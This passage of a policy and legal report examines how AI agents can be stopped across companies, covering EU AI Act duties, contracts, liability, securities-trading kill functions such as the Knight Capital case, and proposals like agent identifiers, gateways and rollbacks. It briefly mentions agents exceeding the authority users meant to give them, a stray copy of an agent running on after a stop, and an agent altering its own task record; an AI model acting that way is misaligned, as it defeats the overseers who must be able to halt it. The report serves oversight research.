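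Recruitment agents typically connect to applicant-tracking software, calendars, email and a company's own personnel database, according to Nannini and colleagues. Whether Article 25(4) covers the email service probably depends on who connected it. If the vendor sells the agent with an email service built in, the vendor and the email company need an agreement. If the recruitment firm connects an account it already had, the vendor may not know which service it is. Recital 88, which explains the article, favours excluding such an account because it describes tools and services that the provider incorporates into the system, though one could still say that the agent "uses" the service.

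The article almost certainly does not cover a job board that the agent merely visits, because the board sells adverts to the firm and supplies nothing to the vendor. If a visit were enough, the vendor of an agent that browses the web would need written agreements with millions of websites. The case for coverage would be stronger if the board and the vendor had built an official connection together.

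Even an email service that must sign an agreement may face no fine for refusing, because the new penalty applies to "providers and operators" and an ordinary email service is neither. The vendor would then be the only company at risk of a fine if the agreement wasn't made, even though both companies were required to make it.

### What a small firm can get from its contracts

The recruitment firm usually accepts a large platform's terms by ticking a box. It has more influence over the agent's vendor, particularly before signing their contract.

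| Matter | Large platform's usual terms | What the firm might get from its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The platform may suspend the customer | The firm may also demand a halt |
| Notice | An email to the account holder, sometimes after the event | A call to a named person within minutes |
| Help in an emergency | Ordinary customer support | A staffed contact and a list of pending actions |
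| Liability | A cap, often a year's fees | A higher cap for a failed stop |

The 2025 terms of Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both cap liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the vendor holds the account with the model provider, as is common, the firm has no contract with the provider and cannot claim even that much.

Platform terms also tend to make customers responsible for whatever their software does. LinkedIn's 2025 user agreement prohibits unauthorised automated access and holds members responsible for everything that happens through their accounts until they close the account or report misuse. A firm whose agent was out of control on LinkedIn would have a contractual reason to report it quickly, even if doing so revealed that it had broken the rules by using an agent.

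Banks are in a much better position because the law requires certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is one of the sector rules that the law firm Steptoe advises companies to check before they deploy agents. Under the Act, a financial firm's contract must oblige the supplier to help during an incident involving its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. A recruitment firm could ask the same email service for the same promise, but the service would have no legal obligation to agree.

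Without such a promise, emergency cooperation is voluntary. Perez describes how antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Those companies faced a shared threat to many of their customers. A job board has much less reason to interrupt its work when one customer's agent has bought too many adverts.

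The kill-switch clauses that the lawyer Nikki Bhargava described to TechTarget are meant to secure a firmer promise, but they bind only the vendor. The firm could ask the vendor to get matching promises from its own suppliers. This might work for the model provider and a built-in email service, but it would not work for a job board that has no contract with the vendor.

A useful clause would set a time limit, such as five minutes from the firm's call, and define "stopped". Otherwise the vendor could halt its program, leave 340 letters in the queue and say it had fulfilled the contract. The clause should also let the firm test the stop once or twice a year and require the vendor to keep the records afterwards.

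A small firm will achieve more with the platforms by choosing carefully than by negotiating. It can choose an email service that lets customers pause a queue, pay for a support plan with a telephone line, and give two employees administrator access. The EU's Data Act offers some help with records. It presumes that a contract term is unfair if one business imposes it on another and the term prevents the second business from getting a copy of data that business provided or generated. The firm could use this rule to ask for its delivery log, but only after the letters had gone.

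### Negligence when a stop comes late

A person who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage. If an agent was stopped late, proving causation means working out what damage an earlier stop would have prevented.

Suppose the email service sends one letter a second. The firm asks it to pause the queue, and the service could do so at 10:02 but takes until 10:05. It sends 180 letters in those three minutes. The delay did not affect the 120 candidates whose letters left between 10:00 and 10:02. Of the other 180, only those the agent wrongly rejected may have lost anything.

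The email service would probably win such a case. Courts seldom hold a company liable in negligence for failing to prevent harm that someone else caused, and many are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The firm would have a better claim if the service's staff had wrongly told it that the queue was paused, because the firm would then have relied on their word.

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also makes a company that handles personal data for a customer liable for damage if it acted against the customer's lawful instructions. If the service received a valid instruction not to send the letters but sent them anyway, a candidate who suffered damage could claim from the service as well as the firm.

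The firm itself is more exposed, because people whom the AI agent rejected for their age can sue under discrimination law without proving that anybody was careless. The vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

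Proving who caused what is difficult in all these cases. Bhargava says a claimant must show how the model, the data and the company's own controls interacted. Jenkins and colleagues argue that records can support a decision on liability only if they show which company controlled each part of the work, what evidence it had, and when it could have intervened.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of this easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's law.

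### Product liability and the manufacturer's control

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm without proving negligence. They must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The recruitment firm therefore cannot recover the price of its unwanted adverts under the directive. A recital also states that discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim.

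The directive would matter more if a hospital's agent kept ordering the wrong drug after a nurse pressed stop. An injured patient could sue the agent's vendor, and a stop button that doesn't stop the agent is plausibly a defect. If the button also failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court would presume the product was defective.

Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect lies in software, a missing safety update or a connected service, provided this was within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A vendor that updates its agent every week will therefore find it hard to argue that a broken stop function was no longer its responsibility.

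Another company's ordering service counts as within the vendor's control if the vendor presents it as part of its agent. But according to a recital, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending a brand. This gives the vendor some incentive to leave customers to connect the service themselves. The vendor could still be liable, because the court must also consider how the agent is affected by other products that people will foreseeably connect to it. A vendor that sells an agent for ordering drugs can foresee that the orders will enter somebody's queue.

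A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as it becomes the provider under the AI Act. If the hospital's contractor had disabled the stop button, the injured patient might have a claim against the contractor or the hospital instead of the vendor.

### Contracts made by software agents

American law has long accepted that software can form a contract without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, provides that two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because software formed it without human review, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

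Both laws treat the software as a tool of whoever uses it. In their commentary, the 1999 Act's drafters foresaw programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to work out the consequences. The Act's rule on mistakes mainly protects a person who makes an error while dealing with another company's software, for example by typing 100 instead of 10. It does not release the recruitment firm from an order for twelve adverts that its own agent placed when the firm wanted three.

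A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to undo an automated trade. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine in 2017, its system made some customers buy cryptocurrency from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. In 2020 Singapore's highest court held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2. Because a program cannot know anything, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that he had not been aware of any mistake by the other side. It stressed that the programs always produced the same output from the same input. A model-driven agent is far less predictable, so its programmer's knowledge would reveal much less about a particular purchase.

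### Whether outsiders must know that the agent has stopped

After a company dismisses a human purchasing agent, the agent's orders can still bind the company. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the company said or did, that the agent still acts for it. Under a similar rule in German law, authority that a company announced directly to an outsider continues towards that outsider until the company notifies them that it has ended.

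The rule does not apply directly to an AI agent because, according to the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of the person using it. But the reason for the rule applies equally. The job board cannot see that the overseer pressed stop at 10:00, and the firm can easily notify it.

Suppose a second copy of the agent program buys a €250 advert at 10:20 with the firm's valid token. If nobody has told the board about the stop, the firm should normally have to pay, because it gave the program the token and the order looks like all the earlier ones. But if the firm reported the stop through the board's proper channel at 10:05, the board can no longer reasonably treat the order as the firm's.

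Revoking a credential should count as notice too. If the board uses self-contained tokens, the firm might revoke its token at 10:05, but the second copy could still buy adverts until 10:45. The board should bear the cost of those purchases, because it received the revocation and chose tokens that it could not cancel at once.

The analogy has limits. A human agent who hears of the dismissal usually stops, but a forgotten copy of a program will carry on, so the firm has more need to give notice. Because the board's software has no beliefs, a court would have to ask what the company running it could reasonably have concluded from the records it held. A sudden run of identical orders might be enough to raise doubt before any notice arrived. The board's terms may also specify what counts as notice, and a message to its general enquiries address may not qualify.

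Notice affects only new contracts, so it does not cancel the twelve adverts already bought. It should prevent the next hourly post if each post is a separate purchase. But if the agent bought a month of hourly posts in a single order, the firm needs a right to cancel that contract to stop them.

### The "liability sponge" objection

Critics of human oversight warn that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not really control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) develops a closely related idea in *Moral Crumple Zones*. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, whose crash in 2009 killed 228 people. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to take over with little warning and confusing information. Elish argues that accounts of such accidents focus on the nearest human's mistakes and overlook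 how the automation helped cause them.

Perez's research gives the objection some support. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. An overseer at the recruitment firm who has a stop button but no login at the email service is in that position. Disciplining that employee for the 340 letters would be unfair and would not make the next stop more effective.

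The objection is much weaker when the firm is the one held liable. The AI Act places the duties of oversight on the deployer, and employers are normally liable to outsiders for mistakes their employees make at work. The firm chose the agent, gave it credentials, decided how much it could spend and expected to profit from its work. If the firm could avoid liability by showing that it had lost control, it would have less reason to obtain that login or hold back the letters.

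Courts and legislators have so far tended to reject companies' attempts to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that another company was at fault.

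A small deployer can still end up bearing its suppliers' risks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite US software companies that have shifted the management of risks onto their users, which works badly when the users lack practical control. Perez contrasts AI deployers with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. A recruitment firm cannot inspect the model and relies on the vendor's instructions.

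The fairest arrangement is for the firm to compensate the people its agent has harmed, then recover the money from whichever company controlled the part that failed. Applicants cannot be expected to work out whether the model, the program or the email service was at fault. Current law achieves the first step more reliably than the second. Suppose the vendor's stop button was defective and the firm had to pay 20 applicants €3,000 each. If the firm paid the vendor €12,000 a year and their contract capped liability at a year's fees, the firm could recover at most €12,000 of the €60,000.

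## Securities trading, where each firm must be able to stop orders

In securities trading, the law already requires several companies in one chain to be able to stop a program's work, and some proposals for AI agents copy this model. In the EU, a trading firm, the broker that gives it access to the market and the exchange must each be able to block or cancel orders. In the United States, the broker has the main duty. Regulators wrote these rules between 2010 and 2017, mostly for programs that follow fixed instructions.

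### From the trading program to the exchange

A trading program decides what to buy or sell, how much, when and at what price. It sends each order to a broker that is a member of the exchange, and the broker checks it and passes it on. The exchange keeps the order in its order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, until another order matches it, and then executes the trade. Until then, the sender can withdraw the order with a cancel message.

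Large orders usually go to market in pieces. Traders call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. The software that splits the parent order and sends the child orders is called a router.

Some brokers also offer direct electronic access, which lets a client trade under the broker's trading code. The client's orders may go through the broker's systems or, under an arrangement called sponsored access, straight to the exchange.

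Suppose a small trading firm's program goes wrong at 10:00, when 60 of its orders have been executed and 340 are waiting at three exchanges. Unlike the recruitment firm, which had sent 60 letters and had 340 queued, the trading firm must be able to withdraw all 340 orders immediately. If its own systems fail, its broker or the exchanges may be able to withdraw them instead.

### Three companies with stop duties in the EU

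The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets rules for trading firms and brokers. Article 12 requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", known in the regulation as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. Unlike the stop clause in the EU AI Act, Article 12 plainly covers pending actions on another company's systems, so halting the program alone would not be enough. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, explained that a firm does not need a single button for all its systems, as long as it can cancel any or all of its orders.

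Article 12 requires a firm to identify the program, and the trader, trading desk or client, behind every order so that it can cancel orders selectively. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. Exchanges and regulators must always be able to reach the people who monitor the program, and the firm must test its contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours.

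A shutdown must not disrupt the market, and the firm needs another way to manage any remaining orders and positions. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

The regulation also requires limits that take effect without human action. The firm must block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, its system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Perez found no comparable restart condition in the AI laws he surveyed.

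A broker that provides direct electronic access must check every client's orders itself, separately from the client's own checks, and only the broker may change the limits used in its checks. Its systems must be able to block or cancel orders that breach those limits, stop all orders from a client, and suspend the client. The broker must also vet clients in advance and give each client, trading desk and trader a unique identification code.

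A broker's clients sometimes pass their access on to their own clients. The broker must then be able to tell the different order flows apart, although it does not need to know whose they are. A recruitment vendor with a single account at its model provider could label each firm's requests in the same way.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to delete them and asks the exchange to do it, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member. A client with sponsored access can make the same request. Job boards have no equivalent duty to their customers.

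Exchanges must also require members to test their connections before trading. The tests cover ordinary cancellation and "cancel on disconnect", which withdraws a member's waiting orders if its connection drops. When this feature is on, killing a trading program also cancels its waiting orders, whereas the recruitment agent's email queue remains intact after the agent is killed.

These kill functions do not undo executed trades. An exchange must be able to revoke trades if certain systems of its own malfunction, and it sets its own policy on erroneous trades. Unless the exchange revokes the trade, a firm that has bought the wrong shares has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

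### The American Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade on an exchange themselves or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or appear to be duplicates.

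These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot run the financial limits on its own trading, even if it understands that trading better than the broker does. The one narrow exception covers certain regulatory checks, such as whether a person may trade a particular security. A broker may, by written contract, let a customer carry out these checks if the customer is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The first broker is still responsible for the whole system. Each year it must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

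Exclusive control prevents a customer from raising its own limit when it is in a hurry or losing money. Most deployers of AI agents can raise theirs, because they set the agent's permissions themselves.

The American rule works mainly by keeping bad orders from reaching an exchange. Unlike the EU regulation, it does not mention a kill function or canceling orders already there. The SEC's first case under the rule showed that a broker also needs to know when to disconnect.

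### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its router sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. The technician copying the code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

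When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter. It received 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customer orders as complete, but the router never received that information.

The router's millions of orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

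Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

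Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its engineers searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. They would have done much better to disconnect the router before looking for the fault.

The SEC found several breaches of the Market Access Rule, two of which let the unwanted orders through. Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market to reject erroneous or duplicate orders, and no automatic block on orders that took the whole firm over a capital limit. Knight also breached its general duty to manage risk, partly because its technology staff lacked clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The rule therefore in effect requires a plan for stopping,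 although it never mentions a kill switch. The other breaches were an incomplete written description of Knight's controls, inadequate reviews of them, and a defective annual certification by its chief executive.

The SEC (2013) announced that October that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The payment was less than 3% of what Knight had lost on the trades. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

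A button that cancelled waiting orders would probably not have saved Knight, because the router kept sending new orders and the market was executing millions of them. An automatic limit would have helped far more. Checks by another broker might also have helped, but Knight was its own broker, so no other broker checked its orders before they reached the market.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

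Trading firms now seem to have better limits than Knight had. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, but some had not defined or recorded who was responsible for them. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the vendor to test them in simulations, and some did not properly understand how the vendor had developed them. A small company that buys an AI agent is likely to know even less about the agent.

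The FCA has also proposed moving the UK's rules for exchanges into its own handbook and adding guidance on outages, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

In the EU, ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what supervisors should expect from firms. It recommends that firms compare the running total of child orders with the parent order in case the program is stuck in a loop, the kind of fault that caused Knight's losses. Traders should not be able to override a hard limit on their own, or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

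A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm should also be able to suspend it "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention". Many deployers of AI agents could not meet that standard, particularly if the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

The briefing describes firms that use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce trading signals. A conventional program then turns these signals into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

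AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, as the briefing notes, so Article 14 of the Act does not require AI trading programs to have a stop function. The older trading rules do require one, in much more detail than Article 14.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, likewise applies its existing rules to generative AI. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider ways to restrict what agents do, but does not create a new stop requirement. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* says FINRA also expects brokers to document changes they make to their financial controls during the trading day.

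FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. This unpredictability is a serious problem for testing, because an agent that passed yesterday may behave differently today. It matters less for a preset limit, which checks the order regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### How far the comparison holds

The trading rules depend on technical conventions that most of the services used by general agents do not share.

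| Feature | Securities trading | Job boards, email and web forms |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Standard details, such as the security, quantity and price | A different format at each service |
| Sender | A code for each client and trader using a broker's access | Often only the customer's account |
| Cancellation | A standard function that members must test | Available at some services, each in its own way |
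| Lost connection | Can trigger cancellation of waiting orders | Queued work usually continues |
| Independent check | The broker's limits on clients' orders | Usually none |
| Final service's duty | The exchange must be able to cancel unexecuted orders | No general duty |

Most of the trading firm's own duties could apply to AI agents now, because vendors and deployers can meet them with little help from outside services. A vendor can build fixed limits into the agent program, outside the model's control. The program can compare the running total with the original instruction, so an agent asked for three adverts cannot buy twelve. It can switch itself off after a set number of repeated actions and wait for a named employee to restart it. The deployer can record which agent and task produced each action, keep someone reachable at all times, and test the stop every year.

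The full kill function is harder to apply to AI agents, because a deployer can promise to cancel pending actions only on services that let it cancel them. A law that copied Article 12 word for word would therefore either keep agents off most websites or make deployers responsible for cancellations they could not make.

The broker's role is also difficult to copy, because no company sits between the recruitment agent and all the services it uses. A company could offer a gateway that held the agent's credentials and checked every request against limits that the deployer could not change. This is feasible for services with an official software interface, and the new payment schemes for agents already check purchases in a similar way. It would work badly for an agent that clicks through websites, since the gateway would have to interpret each click. The law also gives a broker a strong reason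 to check carefully by holding it responsible for trades under its code, whereas no law makes a gateway operator responsible for an agent's letters and adverts.

For online services to play the exchange's role, they would need infrastructure that does not yet exist. Job boards, email services and calendar services would have to accept a common cancel message and follow an agreed rule for pending work when an agent disconnects. They would also need a reliable way to tell which agent sent a request, and existing methods are at an early stage. The Model Context Protocol covers only part of this, since a dropped connection does not end a long task.

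Exchanges have an easier job because they handle similar requests from members they have vetted. A job board may accept any customer who fills in a form, and a small one could not afford an exchange's monitoring staff. Requiring a cancel function would be more realistic for large platforms with official interfaces than for every website an agent might visit.

Even with better infrastructure, automatic limits would catch fewer of a general agent's mistakes than of a trading system's. A broker's software can detect that an order is too large or that a price is far from the market. But a letter that rejects someone because of age may read the same as a fair rejection, so a limit could reduce the number of such letters but could not identify them. The trading model therefore suits the recruitment agent's advert purchases much better than its decisions about candidates.

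## Proposals for sharing stop duties among companies

No law yet spreads stop duties across the companies involved in an AI agent's actions, as the trading rules do for brokers and exchanges. The main evidence for such a law comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez took 1,480 incidents from a May 2026 copy of the database and used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements himself or by rules he had registered beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

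In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but did not. Nobody had the legal authority to carry out or compel a stop in 506 of those cases, and nobody had built the necessary technology in the other 126.

The remaining 241 incidents involved a stop, usually because a company withdrew its product or a regulator or court intervened. Platforms and cloud providers cut the system off in 34 cases, and a built-in technical mechanism stopped it in 32.

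The results for agents look quite different from the rest:

| | Non-agentic systems | Systems that assist a person's decision | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Share stopped | 18% | 23% | 32% |
| Stop absent for lack of legal authority | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Stop absent for lack of technology | 71 | 25 | 30 |

The split of 5 to 30 is weaker evidence about software than it seems, because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. One of his examples of missing technology is a Tesla on Autopilot that could not tell a white lorry from a bright sky. Fixing that required new research, whereas a job board that cannot cancel a customer's stored task needs only an ordinary software feature.

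The database also contains mostly failures. If an overseer halts a recruitment agent after three unwanted adverts, nobody is likely to report it. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few firms used agents. The coding records what halted a system but not whether work continued at another company, so queued tasks may have kept running after some of the 241 stops.

The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to code harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because Perez thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the 632 would fall from 80% to about 41%. The models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. The finding that most systems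 kept running is more robust, since it held for 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

The study therefore gives good reason to require that someone be able to stop an AI system, but it cannot show how much of that duty an email service should bear.

### Duties for model providers, vendors and hosts

Perez proposes requiring whoever controls a stop site to maintain a working stop there and use it when ordered. One organisation, such as a regulator, could order the halt and another, such as a cloud company, could carry it out. In the recruitment example, the model provider, the agent's vendor and the host would each have to be able to halt their own part. The email service would not have this duty, because its queue is not one of his six stop sites.

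Perez also proposes an interruption plan, which comes closer to solving this. Before anyone deploys an agent, the plan would bind every company whose cooperation is needed to stop it. For the recruitment agent, that would include the email service and the job board. The plan could specify who pauses the queue, who deletes the hourly task and how quickly. Perez does not explain who would write it or how a small vendor would persuade a large platform to sign. The idea is more realistic for services where the deployer already has an account than for websites the agent only visits, particularly if each platform published standard terms that any customer could adopt.

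For emergencies, Perez wants legislation that lets the responsible agency give orders to infrastructure companies. These could include cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could order them to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- state its reasons and limit disruption to other users
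- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary
- set the conditions for restarting and name who certifies that they are met

Affected companies could seek prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, by comparison, has no time limit or restart conditions for its orders.

Unwanted adverts would not meet the threshold of serious, imminent harm. Letters that rejected people because of their age might, but they would probably all have been sent before the agency could act. The power better suits a long attack, provided that the agency knows whose agents are responsible and has staff who understand these systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide, and that intermittent checks do not equip regulators to intervene in an agent's actions.

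Gateways that can stop a single agent already exist. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The recruitment firm could use such a product to cut off one agent and keep its others running.

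### Duties for outside services

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one user's session, so two firms using the same recruitment product would have different identifiers. The agent would present its identifier to every service it used. The idea builds on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which suggested linking each action to an agent and to the people and companies behind it.

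If the job board notices that the agent keeps buying the same advert, it can block the agent's identifier and notify the company that runs the agent, in this case the vendor. If the email service reports the same identifier, the vendor can see that both complaints concern one failing agent, shut it down and warn the firm. Ordinary access tokens could not connect the two reports, because each service issues its own. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company receiving the reports might not respond.

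An identifier could also help with restarts. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded instance should keep its old identifier, and that new instances an agent creates should be linked to that agent. The job board could then recognise a second copy of the agent at 10:20, unless somebody had started that copy outside the vendor's system. If the email service stored the identifier with each message, it could hold back the agent's 340 letters and still deliver employees' emails.

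One proposal is to run limited experiments rather than impose a universal requirement, starting with services that handle large payments or contact people. These services could slow down agents without identifiers instead of refusing them. A recruitment agent that both spends money and writes to people would be a sensible early candidate.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that services also create separate channels for agents. In an emergency, a job board could close its agent channel while people, including the agent's overseer, continued to use the website. Closing the channel would be useful if a malicious instruction were spreading from agent to agent, but excessive if one firm's agent were posting unwanted adverts, because it would stop every other customer's agent as well.

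Agents would need a reason to use the separate channel. Chan and colleagues suggest offering them faster service or higher usage limits. They warned in 2025 that getting agents to use the channel might become harder once agents could use ordinary websites well. Many agents now can, so platforms may also have to limit automated use of their normal pages.

The same paper proposes rollbacks, which are agreed ways to undo an agent's actions. For example, the job board might let customers cancel any advert within an hour of an agent buying it. Sellers would probably resist because they could not predict their income, and vendors might take less care if mistakes were easy to reverse. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing the risk of carelessness through insurance, with the user paying a premium or a deductible. A rollback could have recovered the €750 in instant transfers, though it could not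 have unsent the 60 delivered rejections. Rollbacks are also useful when only one service offers them, whereas an identifier has no effect until services recognise it.

A simpler duty would address stored tasks. A job board could cancel the hourly posting after a day unless a person at the firm renewed it, so a forgotten task would publish at most 24 adverts. This would borrow the idea behind processors that need a periodically renewed licence.

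Companies also need a quick way to reach one another. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to get it shut down. The paper calls for shutdown channels between companies and shutdown channels for governments.

Such a channel would have saved the day and a half that OpenAI's warning sat in a public inbox after the break-in at Services Australia. Only a deadline for giving notice would have prevented the much longer delay before OpenAI sent the warning.

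### Standards for identity and revocation

Governments have begun work on agent identity, mostly on guidance. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, how they should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. NIST accepted comments until 2 April. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which helped shape a planned demonstration project.

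Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary guide published in January 2026, also recommends that agents have their own identities, linked to a person or department accountable for them.

Neither effort alone would make the job board act when the recruitment firm revoked its agent's identity. Services would also need a common cancel message and a rule for pending work, as exchanges have.

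### Evidence and fallbacks

The deployer often sees a problem first, but the EU AI Act gives it little influence over what happens next. Perez proposes three changes:

- The provider would give the deployer its validation and testing procedures.
- The deployer would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, instead of to the provider first.
- Credible evidence from a deployer would oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

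If the recruitment firm found that its agent was rejecting older applicants, it could use the third change to force a decision about the product. That decision could protect applicants at the vendor's other customers, but it would come too late to stop the letters sent that morning. The proposal would be stronger if it also covered outside services, since the email service has the best record of which letters went out.

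Perez also wants independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge developers' findings. Connecticut plans a more modest trial from 2027 to 2030, in which up to five organisations will check whether AI models meet risk standards. Participation will be voluntary, and the organisations will have no power to demand access.

His other proposals assume that some stops will fail. Equipment controlled by an agent would need a clearly marked manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test that they could restore them.

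The recruitment firm provides no essential service, so it would not need a formal continuity plan, but it would still benefit from an offline copy of its applicant files. An employee could use the copy to continue hiring by hand, and an agent that had altered its own task record could not corrupt the only list of candidates.

### The risks of stopping too much

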